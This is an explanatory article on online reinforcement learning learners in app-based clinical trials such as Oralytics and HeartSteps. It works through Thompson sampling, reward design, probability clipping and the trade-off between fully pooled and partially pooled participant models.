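# Keeping online reinforcement learning stable in app-based clinical trials: model flexibility and the risk of breakdown

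## How an online learner works inside an app-based trial

Many health apps try to change behaviour by sending users short prompts, such as a reminder to brush or a suggestion to take a walk. A prompt may help or only annoy depending on when it arrives, and nobody knows in advance which moments will help a given person. Some research teams build an online learner into the app, an algorithm that decides when to send prompts and revises its decision rule from participants' data while the trial is running. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. Clinical trials that have used such learners include HeartSteps (physical activity), Oralytics (toothbrushing), MiWaves (cannabis use) and LowSalt4Life 2 (dietary sodium in people with high blood pressure).

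A learner with a richer model of its participants can in principle fit the prompts to each of them more closely. It also needs more data and computing, and it has more ways to fail during a trial that would be hard to repair or repeat. Research teams disagree about how rich to make the model, and their disagreement depends on details of how these learners work.

### Randomising the same person many times

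An ordinary randomised trial assigns each participant once, to a treatment or a comparison group, whereas a micro-randomised trial randomises each participant again at every decision time, meaning every moment when the app may send a prompt. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* sets out a trial in which the app picks at random among three kinds of reminder at each scheduled mealtime, and the researchers check whether the participant logs a meal within two hours. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* describes a daily medication reminder, which yields more than 100 randomisations per person in four months. Because the same person sometimes gets the prompt and sometimes does not, researchers can estimate its short-term effect and see whether that effect fades or depends on the situation.

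The usual form of the design, which *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* reviews, keeps the randomisation probabilities fixed. The first HeartSteps trial, for example, sent 37 sedentary adults an activity suggestion with probability 0.30 at each of five daily decision times for 42 days (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019, *Personalized HeartSteps*). In its successor, HeartSteps V2, a learner set the probability and adjusted it as data came in.

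### One decision from start to finish

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the online learner's whole cycle in the Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient got an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. There were two decision times a day, one before the patient's usual morning brushing and one before the evening brushing, for a total of 140 per person.

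On the day of an evening prompt decision, a scheduled job on a server fetches the latest data from the toothbrush and the app. The software uses these data to assemble the context, which is the information about the participant that the learner uses at that decision time: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person has brushed over the past week, how many prompts they have had in that week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The learner combines the context with its current estimates to compute a randomisation probability. If this is 0.6, the software adds a prompt to the participant's schedule with a 60% chance. The phone downloads the schedule when the participant opens the app and shows any prompt at the scheduled time.

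The participant then either brushes or doesn't. From the sensor record, the system calculates the reward, which is the measured short-term outcome that the learner tries to increase. In Oralytics, the reward is brushing quality minus a penalty for prompts that are likely to wear the participant out. The next morning's job saves the context, action and reward as one row of data.

The decision rule stays fixed until Sunday, when the learner refits its model to every row of data from every participant. It then uses the new estimates for all decisions until the following Sunday.

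An online learner makes decisions and updates on separate schedules, which vary widely between trials. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial at the slow end of the range.

| Trial | Decision times | Reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps V2 | Five a day | Steps in the next 30 minutes, on a log scale | Every night |
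| Oralytics | Two a day | Brushing quality, less a charge for burden | Every Sunday |
| LowSalt4Life 2 | Each arrival at a grocery store or restaurant | Whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes | Two and four months after the participant joins |

The LowSalt4Life 2 team expected only two to four decision times a week, so the learner would have 16 to 32 observations from each participant at the first update. More frequent updates would have required more computing and added little information. The trial uses opening the app as a stand-in for eating less salt, because no sensor can measure salt intake half an hour after someone walks into a restaurant.

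### From data to a probability

The learners in these trials are contextual bandits or modified versions of them. A contextual bandit picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the current context and assumes that the action won't affect later contexts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption is usually false for people, since today's prompt may change how someone responds tomorrow. Teams accept the assumption because a model of immediate rewards is much easier to fit than a model of how a person changes.

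A learner that always took the action with the better current estimate would soon stop collecting evidence about the other one. Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method, avoids this by choosing each action with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. The team begins with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters before any data are collected. The data update the prior to a posterior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data and is used to calculate the probability that each action is best. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for comparing two medical treatments. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), technology companies rediscovered it in the 2000s.

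HeartSteps and Oralytics both model the benefit of a prompt as a weighted sum of context features. Write f(s) for the features in context s and β for the weights, so that the benefit is f(s)ᵀβ. If the posterior for β is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then the benefit in that context is also normal, with mean m = f(s)ᵀμ and variance d² = f(s)ᵀΣf(s). The probability that a prompt does more good than silence is then

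P(benefit > 0) = Φ(m / d),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, use the same expression for trials that compare two treatments.

Suppose the team's prior for the benefit in some context has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data alone give an estimated benefit of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.58. Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The data have a precision of about 3 and the prior has a precision of 1, so the posterior mean is three quarters of 0.4, or 0.3, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.5. The pull from 0.4 down to 0.3 is called shrinkage. The learner then sends a prompt with probability Φ(0.3 / 0.5) = Φ(0.6), which is about 0.73.

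With a posterior mean of 0.9 and the same standard deviation, the ratio is 1.8 and the probability is about 0.96. The probability would also reach 0.96 with a mean of 0.3 if more data reduced the standard deviation to 0.17. Thompson sampling responds to how likely a prompt is to help under the model, and only indirectly to how much it helps. A tiny benefit estimated with great certainty therefore leads to a prompt nearly every time. The deployed learners modify this method slightly. HeartSteps V2 compares the benefit with an estimate of later negative effects instead of with zero, and Oralytics replaces the hard cutoff at zero with a smooth curve, which makes its probabilities more replicable.

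Clipping keeps the randomisation probability away from 0 and 1. LowSalt4Life 2 caps it at 0.95, which would slightly lower the 0.96 in the example. HeartSteps V2 keeps it between 0.1 and 0.8. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) set out a narrower range for Oralytics, from 0.35 to 0.75. Within that range, the two cases in the example come out at 0.73 and 0.75, so moderate and strong evidence lead to almost the same behaviour, which is a real loss of personalisation.

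Liao and colleagues give two reasons to cap the probability of sending a prompt, despite the drawbacks. First, the analysis after the trial often weights each observation by one over the probability of the action taken. If the learner sends prompts with probability 0.96, each withheld prompt gets a weight of 25, and a handful of these observations can swing the result. A cap of 0.95 limits that weight to 20, and a cap of 0.8 limits it to 5. Second, people's responses change over time. In the first HeartSteps trial, the effect of a suggestion shrank the longer participants stayed in the study, and a learner that always sent suggestions could not have detected this change.

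Pawel and Held agree that unmodified Thompson sampling is erratic, because its probabilities keep fluctuating instead of settling at one half when two treatments are equally good. But they object to capping the probabilities, because a capped probability is no longer a genuine posterior and so cannot serve as the prior for the next round. This objection has little force against HeartSteps V2, which clips only the probability used to randomize treatment and carries the unclipped posterior into the next update.

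### Why a trial is harder than a commercial app

An online learner in an app-based trial has much less data than one on a large website. Oralytics had 79 participants with 140 decision times each, about 11,000 in all, and a large website may serve that many visitors in minutes. Participants also join gradually, about five every two weeks in Oralytics, so the learner has almost no data when the earliest ones start. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* argues that if Thompson sampling is good enough for web traffic, where advertising revenue is at stake, the case for adaptive allocation is at least as strong where patients' outcomes are at stake. The comparison of stakes is fair, but it doesn't account for the difference in data.

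The learner has limited data, and the data are very noisy. A wristband counts stray hand movements as steps. In an earlier toothbrushing study, which the Oralytics team used to plan its learner, participants did not brush at all in about 40% of the brushing windows. Mood, stress and company all affect whether someone acts on a prompt, but the app has no data on them, and the effect it is trying to detect tends to be small. Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the expected reward lost by not always taking the best available action, and many algorithms come with proofs that regret grows slowly over time. Gazi and colleagues observe that an algorithm with such a guarantee can still do very badly early on, and in a ten-week trial the early period is a large part of a participant's time.

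Unlike a company, a trial team mostly cannot change an algorithm it dislikes. The learner keeps updating its estimates during the trial, but its procedure for doing so must stay fixed. The US National Institutes of Health requires the trials it funds to register their design in advance, and in these trials the learner is part of the treatment being tested. If the team rewrites the learner halfway through, other scientists can no longer tell what the participants received. Trella and colleagues compare design decisions to a "one-way door" for this reason.

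The team also cannot rerun the weeks affected by a fault. Trials take years to prepare, and a participant who has spent ten weeks with a faulty app cannot start again as a new one. The fault also affects the data collected afterwards. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which past data shape the learner's decisions, the decisions shape what people do, and what people do becomes the next batch of data. Correcting the code later does not recover the data that a sound learner would have collected.

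### What counts as safe, and what counts as broken

App prompts, such as reminders to brush one's teeth, pose milder safety risks than drugs do. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) ties safety to algorithm fidelity, the learner's responsibility to safeguard participants and preserve the scientific usefulness of the data. Too many prompts interrupt and burden participants, who may stop noticing them (habituation) or leave the trial. Too few prompts deprive participants of the treatment's potential benefit. The software can also drain the phone's battery or fill its storage. In HeartSteps V2, the app sends no suggestion when sensors indicate that the participant may be driving.

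A safe learner must also protect the trial's data. It can make good decisions for every participant and still ruin the trial, for example if the software fails to save the probability it used for each decision. Analysts need those probabilities to answer the main question in Oralytics, which is whether sending a prompt, compared with not sending one, improves brushing soon afterwards. Without them, that question would remain unanswered after participants had spent ten weeks in the trial.

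Ghosh and colleagues distinguish engineering instability from algorithmic instability. Engineering instability comes from inconsistent code, mismatched software environments and deployment faults. Algorithmic instability comes from learning procedures with no practical guarantee of converging, or from abrupt changes to the model's logic. The distinction matters for the argument over flexibility because the remedies differ. A simpler model can help when there is too little data to support a larger one, but it does little about a crashed server.

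The two kinds of problem can overlap. A faulty sensor feed can give the learner malformed rewards, which make the refitted model wrong even if its mathematics is sound. The feedback loop can also make a small error last. If a few unlucky evenings lead the learner to underrate evening prompts, it sends fewer of them and so collects less of the data that would correct the estimate. Clipping limits the damage because the app still sends some evening prompts.

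Gonzalez and colleagues give the most concrete definition of algorithmic failure. LowSalt4Life 2 uses a Bayesian logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with some parameters for the whole group and others for each participant. No exact formula gives its posterior, so Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates it by drawing long chains of random samples. The team counts the model as "breaking" if the fit stops with an error and produces no draws, or if the draws do not form a reasonable posterior because the chains fail to mix and so have not properly explored the plausible values. Either can happen when the model has little data or too many predictors and interactions. A common cause is separation, in which the context perfectly predicts the outcome.

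HeartSteps V2 and Oralytics use linear models with normal priors. The posterior has an exact formula, so there is no danger of sampling chains failing to mix, but numerical overflow and corrupted data can still cause a breakdown. Breakdown here means failing to produce a usable new decision rule. This is narrower than poor performance, because a learner can refit every Sunday without an error and still produce a rule that helps no participants.

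### Three criteria and the choices they leave open

In their 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues propose judging a candidate learner by its personalisation, computability and stability. They adapted a scheme that the statistician Bin Yu devised for data science, replacing predictive accuracy with personalisation.

Personalisation is the extent to which the learner's choices raise each participant's average reward. The guidelines recommend looking at the 25th percentile of participants as well as the average, because a good average can hide people whom the learner serves badly. Computability means that the learner can do its work on time with the data, engineers and money the trial has. The Oralytics team wanted to use the morning's brushing as context for the evening decision, but gave the idea up because the data would arrive only if the participant happened to open the app in between.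 Trella and colleagues also count clipping as a computability constraint, imposed by the later analysis. Stability means that the learner runs without constant human attention and performs acceptably across a range of plausible conditions, including ones in which participants differ sharply or respond less as the weeks go by. Teams test for this in simulated trials before the real one starts.

These criteria conflict, and research teams balance them differently. Some fit a single model to everyone, while others give each participant their own parameters and pull them towards the group average when data are limited. Teams also differ over how many context variables and interactions the model should contain, and whether to decide that before the trial or use the incoming data to decide. They also handle delayed effects differently. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) describes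 recently deployed learners as Thompson sampling bandits that handle change through hand-made features, such as the number of recent prompts, and proposes an explicit model of how a participant's engagement changes over time as an alternative. Teams must also choose how strongly the prior should constrain the model, and whether the learner should update every night, every week, every two months or, on the most cautious view, only after the last participant has finished.

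## The case for one simple model shared by all participants

The Oralytics learner has only 15 weights, which all participants share, and a single formula updates them every Sunday. The team reasoned that each participant would supply only 140 noisy observations and that nobody could rerun the trial, so the model should be able to learn from little data and have few ways to fail.

### Whose data the later analyses use

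Most later analyses of Oralytics cover fewer people than the 79 who enrolled. The system incorrectly saved seven participants' records, almost 9% of the sample, so Trella and colleagues analyse 72 in their paper on the deployed learner. No choice of model would have prevented this loss. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), a study of prompt timing, excludes four more participants. One had less than a week of usable brushing times, and three had given usual brushing times between midnight and 4 a.m., which corrupted their data.

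### The reward and its charge for burden

The learner is built to increase brushing quality, Q = min(B − P, 180), where B is brushing time and P is time spent pressing too hard, both in seconds. The cap of 180 keeps the learner from encouraging people to over-brush.

The reward is Q minus a charge C for prompts that are likely to wear the participant out. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set the charge for sending a prompt at

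C = ξ₁ · 1[B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ · 1[Ā > 0.8].

Here B̄ is the participant's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of that week's decision times at which the learner chose a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent days. The symbol 1[·] equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Withholding a prompt carries no penalty. The first term reflects the team's belief that people who already brush well tire of prompts sooner.

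The team planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100. At those values, if a good brusher has been getting prompts 60% of the time, another prompt is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds of quality brushing. Above 80%, the two penalties total 200, which is more than the highest possible quality score.

In simulated trials, learning algorithms with no penalty for prompting produced the worst brushing in every condition. But the test favoured the penalty, because the simulated participants lost interest in prompts under the same conditions that trigger it. Real people may tire of prompts in other ways. The penalty still has a practical advantage, since it lets a contextual bandit partly account for later effects without adding any parameters to learn.

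### A linear model with action centring

The five features in f(s) are the four pieces of context described earlier and a constant equal to 1. Time of day is 0 for morning and 1 for evening, and app opening is 1 if the participant opened the app the day before. The past week's brushing quality and share of decision times with a prompt are rescaled from −1 to 1.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, model the reward as

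R = f(s)ᵀα₀ + π f(s)ᵀα₁ + (A − π) f(s)ᵀβ + ε.

A is 1 if the learner sends a prompt and 0 otherwise, π is the randomisation probability, and ε is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The deployed learner keeps π between 0.2 and 0.8, a wider range than the team's 2022 guidelines proposed. The first two terms form the baseline, which is the same whether or not the learner sends a prompt. The benefit of a prompt is f(s)ᵀβ. Each of the three sets of weights has five entries, for a total of 15.

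A more obvious equation would multiply f(s)ᵀβ by A alone. Subtracting π from A, a step called action centring, protects the estimated benefit from errors in the baseline. Suppose that prompts have no effect, that people brush for 60 seconds in the morning and 80 in the evening, and that the baseline leaves out the time of day. Suppose also that the learner sends prompts on 30% of mornings and 70% of evenings. Brushing then averages 74 seconds after a prompt and 66 seconds without one, because most prompts go out in the evening. The uncentred model would wrongly estimate that prompts add 8 seconds of brushing.

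Centring removes this false effect. In any context, A equals 1 with probability π, so A − π averages zero in both the morning and the evening. It is therefore uncorrelated with every feature of the context, including those the baseline leaves out or gets wrong. The baseline's errors add noise to the estimate of β but do not bias it.

The protection depends on knowing the exact probability behind each decision, and it covers only the baseline. If the benefit of a prompt depends on something missing from f(s), such as whether it is a weekend, β can describe only an average benefit. In their 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues point out that centring also lets the baseline use information that arrives after a decision but before the next update, because the learner needs only f(s)ᵀβ to make the decision.

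### Why the update always has an answer

To update the model, the learner turns each past decision into a row of 15 numbers: f(s), π f(s) and (A − π) f(s). Let Φ be the matrix of all these rows, R the list of all rewards and θ the list of all 15 weights. The prior for θ is normal with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is, apart from a constant,

−½ [ (R − Φθ)ᵀ(R − Φθ)/σ² + (θ − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(θ − μ₀) ].

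The first term penalises weights that fit the data badly, and the second penalises weights far from the prior. Both are quadratic in θ, so the posterior is again a normal distribution. Multiplying out the brackets gives a squared part, θᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)θ, and a linear part, −2θᵀ(ΦᵀR/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹μ₀). Completing the square then gives the posterior covariance and mean:

Σ = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹

μ = Σ(ΦᵀR/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹μ₀).

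This is the same precision weighting as in the earlier single-number example, where a prior mean of 0 pulled an estimate of 0.4 down to 0.3.

A method that approaches its answer in steps can fail to converge, but this calculation has no steps to repeat. The only operation that could fail is inverting the matrix, and the prior rules that out. For any vector v other than zero,

vᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)v = ‖Φv‖²/σ² + vᵀΣ₀⁻¹v.

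The first term on the right cannot be negative and the second is always positive, so their sum is a matrix that can be inverted whatever the data. If nobody opens the app during the first week, for example, ordinary least squares has no unique estimate for the app-opening weights, but this formula returns their prior values. The calculation also stays small, because the totals ΦᵀΦ and ΦᵀR together contain only 135 distinct numbers, whether the learner has ten rows of data or 11,000.

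The guarantee covers only the algebra, not the overflow and corrupted data mentioned earlier, although the team rescaled the features partly to keep the calculation numerically stable. The model also has a statistical drawback. Because it treats σ² as known, the rewards do not appear in the formula for Σ, so for a given set of contexts and actions the learner's uncertainty shrinks at the same rate however poor its predictions are. The team used data from a pilot study to fix σ² at 3,878, a standard deviation of about 62 seconds.

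### A prior from nine people

An early plan took the prior from ROBAS 2, a toothbrushing study of 32 people. None of them received prompts, so the study gave no evidence about the effect of prompts. The final prior came from the Oralytics pilot, in which nine participants used an early version of the learner for 35 days.

The team fitted the 15-weight model separately to each of the nine pilot participants and divided each weight by the standard deviation of that person's outcomes. It treated a feature as important if the average of its standardised weights was above 0.15 or below −0.15. For important features, the team set the prior mean and standard deviation to the weight's mean and standard deviation across the nine participants. For the others, it set the prior mean to zero and halved the observed standard deviation, which pulls those weights more strongly towards zero. Trella and colleagues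 describe the choice of one half as arbitrary. The table gives the resulting prior means in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Feature | Baseline (α₀) | Benefit of a prompt (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Evening | 18 (73) | 0 (12) |
| Past week's brushing | 0 (25) | 0 (33) |
| Past week's prompts | 30 (95) | 0 (35) |
| Opened the app the day before | 0 (27) | 53 (56) |
| Constant | 73 (83) | 0 (17) |

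The team departed from the pilot data on one weight, the constant term in the benefit of a prompt. It averaged −57 seconds in the pilot, which suggested that prompts made people brush worse, and it easily passed the threshold for importance. The team thought that a prompt could not plausibly harm the brushing session right after it, so they set the prior mean to zero.

That belief is reasonable, but in the pilot this weight largely cancelled the one for opening the app. The two pilot estimates add up to a loss of about 5 seconds in the morning for someone who had opened the app the day before, with the other features at mid-range. The prior includes the estimate of 53 seconds but not the one of −57, so it predicts a gain of 53 seconds in the same situation.

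Pooling data across participants limits the damage from a poor prior because the data outweigh the prior sooner. If we consider each weight separately, a decision made at even odds adds 0.25/σ² to the precision of the estimated benefit. About five decisions with the app-opening feature present carry as much information as the prior on that feature's weight, and about 54 decisions match the tighter prior on the constant. A single participant would take almost four weeks to supply 54 decisions, while a dozen would take less than three days.

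At the start of the trial, however, the learner chose prompts from the prior alone. It updated its estimates in the background but did not use them until the first Sunday after the fifteenth participant had started. The team expected this period to last about five weeks.

### How the candidates compared

For their 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues tested six candidate learners in simulated trials. Three used the linear model, and three used a zero-inflated Poisson model, which first estimates whether the person will brush at all and then for how long. The Poisson model seemed well suited because people often skip brushing, and the team expected it to perform best. Each kind of model came in three versions: one model per participant, one for every four participants, and one for all 72.

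The team based the simulated participants on ROBAS 2 and added plausible prompt effects, since that study had sent no prompts. They ran 100 trials in each of four environments, which differed in whether behaviour drifted over time and whether prompts had the same effect on everyone. The reward in this comparison was brushing time in seconds, capped at 180. The table shows the results for the environment without drift in which prompt effects differed between people.

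| Reward model | Participants per model | Average reward | 25th percentile of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 1 | 100.0 | 67.9 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 4 | 100.5 | 68.9 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 72 | 100.8 | 69.4 |
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 65.6 |
| Linear | 4 | 99.8 | 68.0 |
| Linear | 72 | 101.3 | 69.8 |

The fully pooled linear model had the highest score on both measures in all four environments. Its average reward was 4 to 6 seconds higher than that of the linear model fitted separately to each participant. Its lead over the fully pooled Poisson model was only 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, or about one standard error. The simulations are therefore good evidence for pooling the linear model, but only weak evidence for preferring it to the Poisson model.

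Trella and colleagues suggest that the Poisson model lost because it has more parameters and so needs more data. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the Poisson model beat the linear model by about 3 to 4 seconds in every environment when each model learned from only one participant. Data were scarcest there, so it should have done worst against the linear model. They also acknowledge that they gave the linear model a noise variance taken from ROBAS 2, the same data used to build the simulated participants, which may have helped it.

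The better argument for the linear model is that it is easier to run. The Poisson model has no exact update formula, and the paper reports that approximating its posterior took more computation and was numerically unstable. When two models score almost the same, it makes sense to choose the one that cannot fail to converge.

We can learn little about sharing data among similar people from the versions with four participants per model, because the team grouped participants by the date they joined.

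Before the main trial, the team again compared full pooling with no pooling, using simulated participants based on ROBAS 3, a later study of 31 people. They created 12 environments by varying the size of prompt effects and how quickly people stopped responding, and tried four combinations of other settings in each. Full pooling had the higher average in all 48 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 seconds. At the 25th percentile of participants, no pooling did better in three of the 48, each time by less than one standard error. Daily updates did little better than weekly ones, so the team chose weekly updates, which also made the later statistical analysis less demanding.

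### Participants who differ from the average

The main objection to a shared model is that it may serve unusual participants badly. Two people in the same context get the same randomisation probability, however differently they respond to prompts. Suppose a prompt in some context adds 10 seconds of brushing for four people in five and takes away 10 seconds for the fifth. The shared estimate will settle near a gain of 6 seconds, and the learner will send prompts to everyone about as often as clipping allows. More data will only make that estimate more precise. The context includes each person's recent brushing and app use, which helps somewhat, but people with identical records can still respond in opposite ways.

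Trella and colleagues accept that participants probably differ, but argue that one person's data are too few and too noisy to show how. Their own estimate of the noise supports this. With a standard deviation of 62 seconds and 140 decision times split evenly between prompts and no prompts, the standard error of one person's average benefit from prompts is 62 × √(1/70 + 1/70), or about 10.5 seconds, on the last day of the trial. After two weeks, it is about 24 seconds.

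Pooling the data of all 79 participants reduces the standard error to about 1.2 seconds, but it adds an error for each person equal to the difference between that person's true benefit and the average. Even at the end of the trial, the pooled estimate is therefore more accurate overall unless people's true benefits typically differ from the average by more than about 10 seconds.

After the trial, the team built a simulated version of each of the 72 participants with usable data and reran the trial 500 times with each kind of learner. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with full pooling and 69.4 with no pooling. At the 25th percentile of participants, the scores were nearly identical, at 43.05 and 43.02. The team concluded that pooling was worthwhile. The average gain of 0.3 seconds is very small, but it did not appear to leave the lowest-scoring quarter of participants worse off.

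These simulations could not test the objection fully, because no simulated participant brushed worse immediately after a prompt, as the fifth person in the example does. The team also fitted each participant's prompt effects with a prior that pulled them towards zero, which may have understated how much people differ. None of the team's comparisons included a learner that gives each participant their own weights and draws those weights towards the group average.

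### What the learner learned

Trella and colleagues also checked whether the learner had found contexts in which prompts help or do not help. For each of 16 contexts, they divided the estimated benefit after each weekly update by its posterior standard deviation. Because a steady rise in this ratio can come from chance as well as learning, they reran the trial 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that context, and compared the real path of the ratio with the simulated ones.

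The paper highlights three of these situations. In the evening, for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before, the learner estimated that prompts help, and the real path moved well away from those in simulated trials where prompts had no effect. In the morning, for people who had brushed fairly well, received prompts about 45% of the time and opened the app, it estimated that prompts are ineffective, and the comparison again suggested real learning. In the morning, for people who had brushed poorly, received prompts about 45% of the time and not opened the app, the ratio also seemed to show a benefit, but the simulated trials produced very similar paths.

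This is decent evidence that a model with 15 shared weights can detect real differences between contexts in a trial of this size. It is weaker evidence than 16 separate confirmations would be, because the model uses the same five benefit weights for all 16 contexts.

The finding for fairly good brushers who had opened the app is the most informative, because the prior predicted a gain of 53 seconds in that context and the data contradicted it. But part of the change may come from the penalty for burden. That context falls just short of both thresholds for the penalty, but a linear model cannot reproduce a sudden threshold and spreads some of the penalty to nearby contexts. The algorithm's estimate that prompts were ineffective there may therefore be partly due to the team having penalized them in similar contexts.

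## The case for models that adapt to each participant by partial pooling

A shared model cannot distinguish two people who have the same recorded context but respond to a prompt in opposite ways. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) attributes such differences to things the sensors don't record. Someone caring for a relative may be unable to take a suggested walk, while someone with a free evening can, yet the app may record the same hour, place and step count for both.

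A separate model for each participant could capture how participants differ, but it learns slowly from a few noisy observations a day. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each participant their own parameters but draws these towards the group average when that participant has little data. In statistics, a participant's deviations from the average are called random effects, and a model with both shared and personal parameters is called a mixed-effects model. Supporters of these models argue that the extra parameters are acceptable because they have little influence until the data support them.

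### How much a person's own data count

Suppose that the true benefit of a prompt varies between people with standard deviation τ, and that each observation measures one person's benefit with noise of standard deviation σ. After n observations, the partially pooled estimate for that person is

w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

This is the same precision weighting as before, with the group average as the prior mean. If τ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then after 16 observations τ² and σ²/n are both 0.25, so the person's own data get a weight of 0.5. After 64 observations, σ²/n is 0.0625 and the weight is 0.8.

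A participant's own data might average −0.5 in a group that averages 0.3. Before this person provides any data, the estimate is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and Thompson sampling sends a prompt with probability 0.73. After 16 observations, the estimate is −0.1 and the probability is 0.39. After 64, the estimate is −0.34 and the probability is 0.06 before clipping, whereas a fully pooled learner would still treat this person like everyone else.

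The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in one person's estimated benefit under each approach, if the group average is known exactly.

| Observations per person | Separate models | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Partial pooling performs best in every row partly because the calculation uses the true values of τ and σ. A learning algorithm has to estimate them, and a bad estimate of τ can cancel the advantage.

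A real trial also requires more data than the example suggests. The app either sends a prompt or doesn't, so no single decision time measures the prompt's benefit. If the app sends prompts half the time, each decision time provides a quarter of the information assumed above, and a participant would need 64 decision times for their own data to get a weight of 0.5 and 256 for a weight of 0.8. Oralytics had 140 per person. If its participants' true benefits had varied with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the weight on a person's own data would have been about 0.48 on the last day. The typical error in the estimated benefit would then have been about 7 seconds, compared with about 10 under either full pooling or separate estimates for each participant. After two weeks the weight would have been only 0.15, and partial pooling would have behaved much like full pooling.

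### Estimating how much people differ

IntelligentPooling is a Thompson sampling learner that Tomkins and colleagues developed for HeartSteps. It models participant i's reward as

R = φ(s, a)ᵀwᵢ + ε, with wᵢ = w_pop + uᵢ.

Here φ(s, a) is the vector of features of the context and action, w_pop is the vector of weights for the whole population, and uᵢ is participant i's deviation from those weights. The deviations are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance Σᵤ. The model is fully pooled when Σᵤ is zero and approaches a separate model for each participant as Σᵤ grows.

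Researchers rarely know Σᵤ before a trial, and the choice has lasting effects. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, point out that the prior for the population weights matters less as data accumulate, whereas Σᵤ continues to control the degree of pooling. IntelligentPooling therefore estimates Σᵤ and the noise variance σ² during the trial, using a method called empirical Bayes. It chooses the values that make the rewards observed so far most probable, after averaging over all possible weights. This means maximising

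−½ [ R̃ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹R̃ + log det(K + σ²I) + n log 2π ],

where R̃ is the list of n rewards minus their prior predictions, and K describes how closely the model expects any two of them to vary together. Two rewards from one person share both w_pop and uᵢ, while rewards from different people share only w_pop. If one person's rewards resemble each other more than the shared weights can explain, the maximum moves towards a larger Σᵤ. The log det term stops the variances from growing without limit.

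Tomkins and colleagues tested IntelligentPooling on simulated participants based on the first HeartSteps trial. The simulated populations ranged from people who all responded alike to people who differed widely. The team ran 50 trials in every setting, each with 32 people who took part for ten weeks. IntelligentPooling had on average 26% lower regret than a state-of-the-art method. The size of the gain depends on how much people differ, since full pooling did very well when everyone responded alike.

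One simulated population had two hidden groups. The learner chose between a walking suggestion and a brief message against sitting, and the walking suggestion was the better choice in 75% of contexts for group one and 25% for group two. The probability of sending the walking suggestion was clipped to between 0.1 and 0.8, so a learner that always gave the better option the highest probability allowed would send the suggestion about 63% of the time to group one and 28% to group two.

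| Learner | Suggestions to group one | Suggestions to group two |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with clipping | 63% | 28% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% |
| Separate models | 65% | 49% |
| Full pooling | 49% | 46% |

Full pooling barely distinguished the groups. Gang of Bandits, an earlier method that shares data between people linked in a predefined similarity network, did nearly as well as IntelligentPooling on this measure. But Tomkins and colleagues built that network from the simulation's ground truth and then added some false links. A real trial would have no such network, so IntelligentPooling has the practical advantage of not needing one.

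### A pilot with ten people

Tomkins and colleagues then used IntelligentPooling for ten participants in the 90-day HeartSteps V2 trial. The learner also used data from ten people who had joined earlier, which included 107 observations by the day the first new participant started. Each person had up to 450 decision times, but the app could send a suggestion at only about 23% of them, or roughly 100. At the others, for example, the person was already active or the watch had lost its connection. Because the pilot had so few participants, the team allowed only two random effects, one for the person's average activity and one for their average response to suggestions.

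The pilot showed that the learner could run in a live trial, producing its probabilities on time without disrupting the rest of the app. It also showed some signs of personalisation. In one context, the model estimated a positive effect for one participant and found little evidence of any effect for another, whom full pooling might have prompted too often. The learner's probabilities also moved further from those of a fully pooled model as a person supplied more data, but the evidence for this was weak (correlation 0.56, ten people, p < 0.1).

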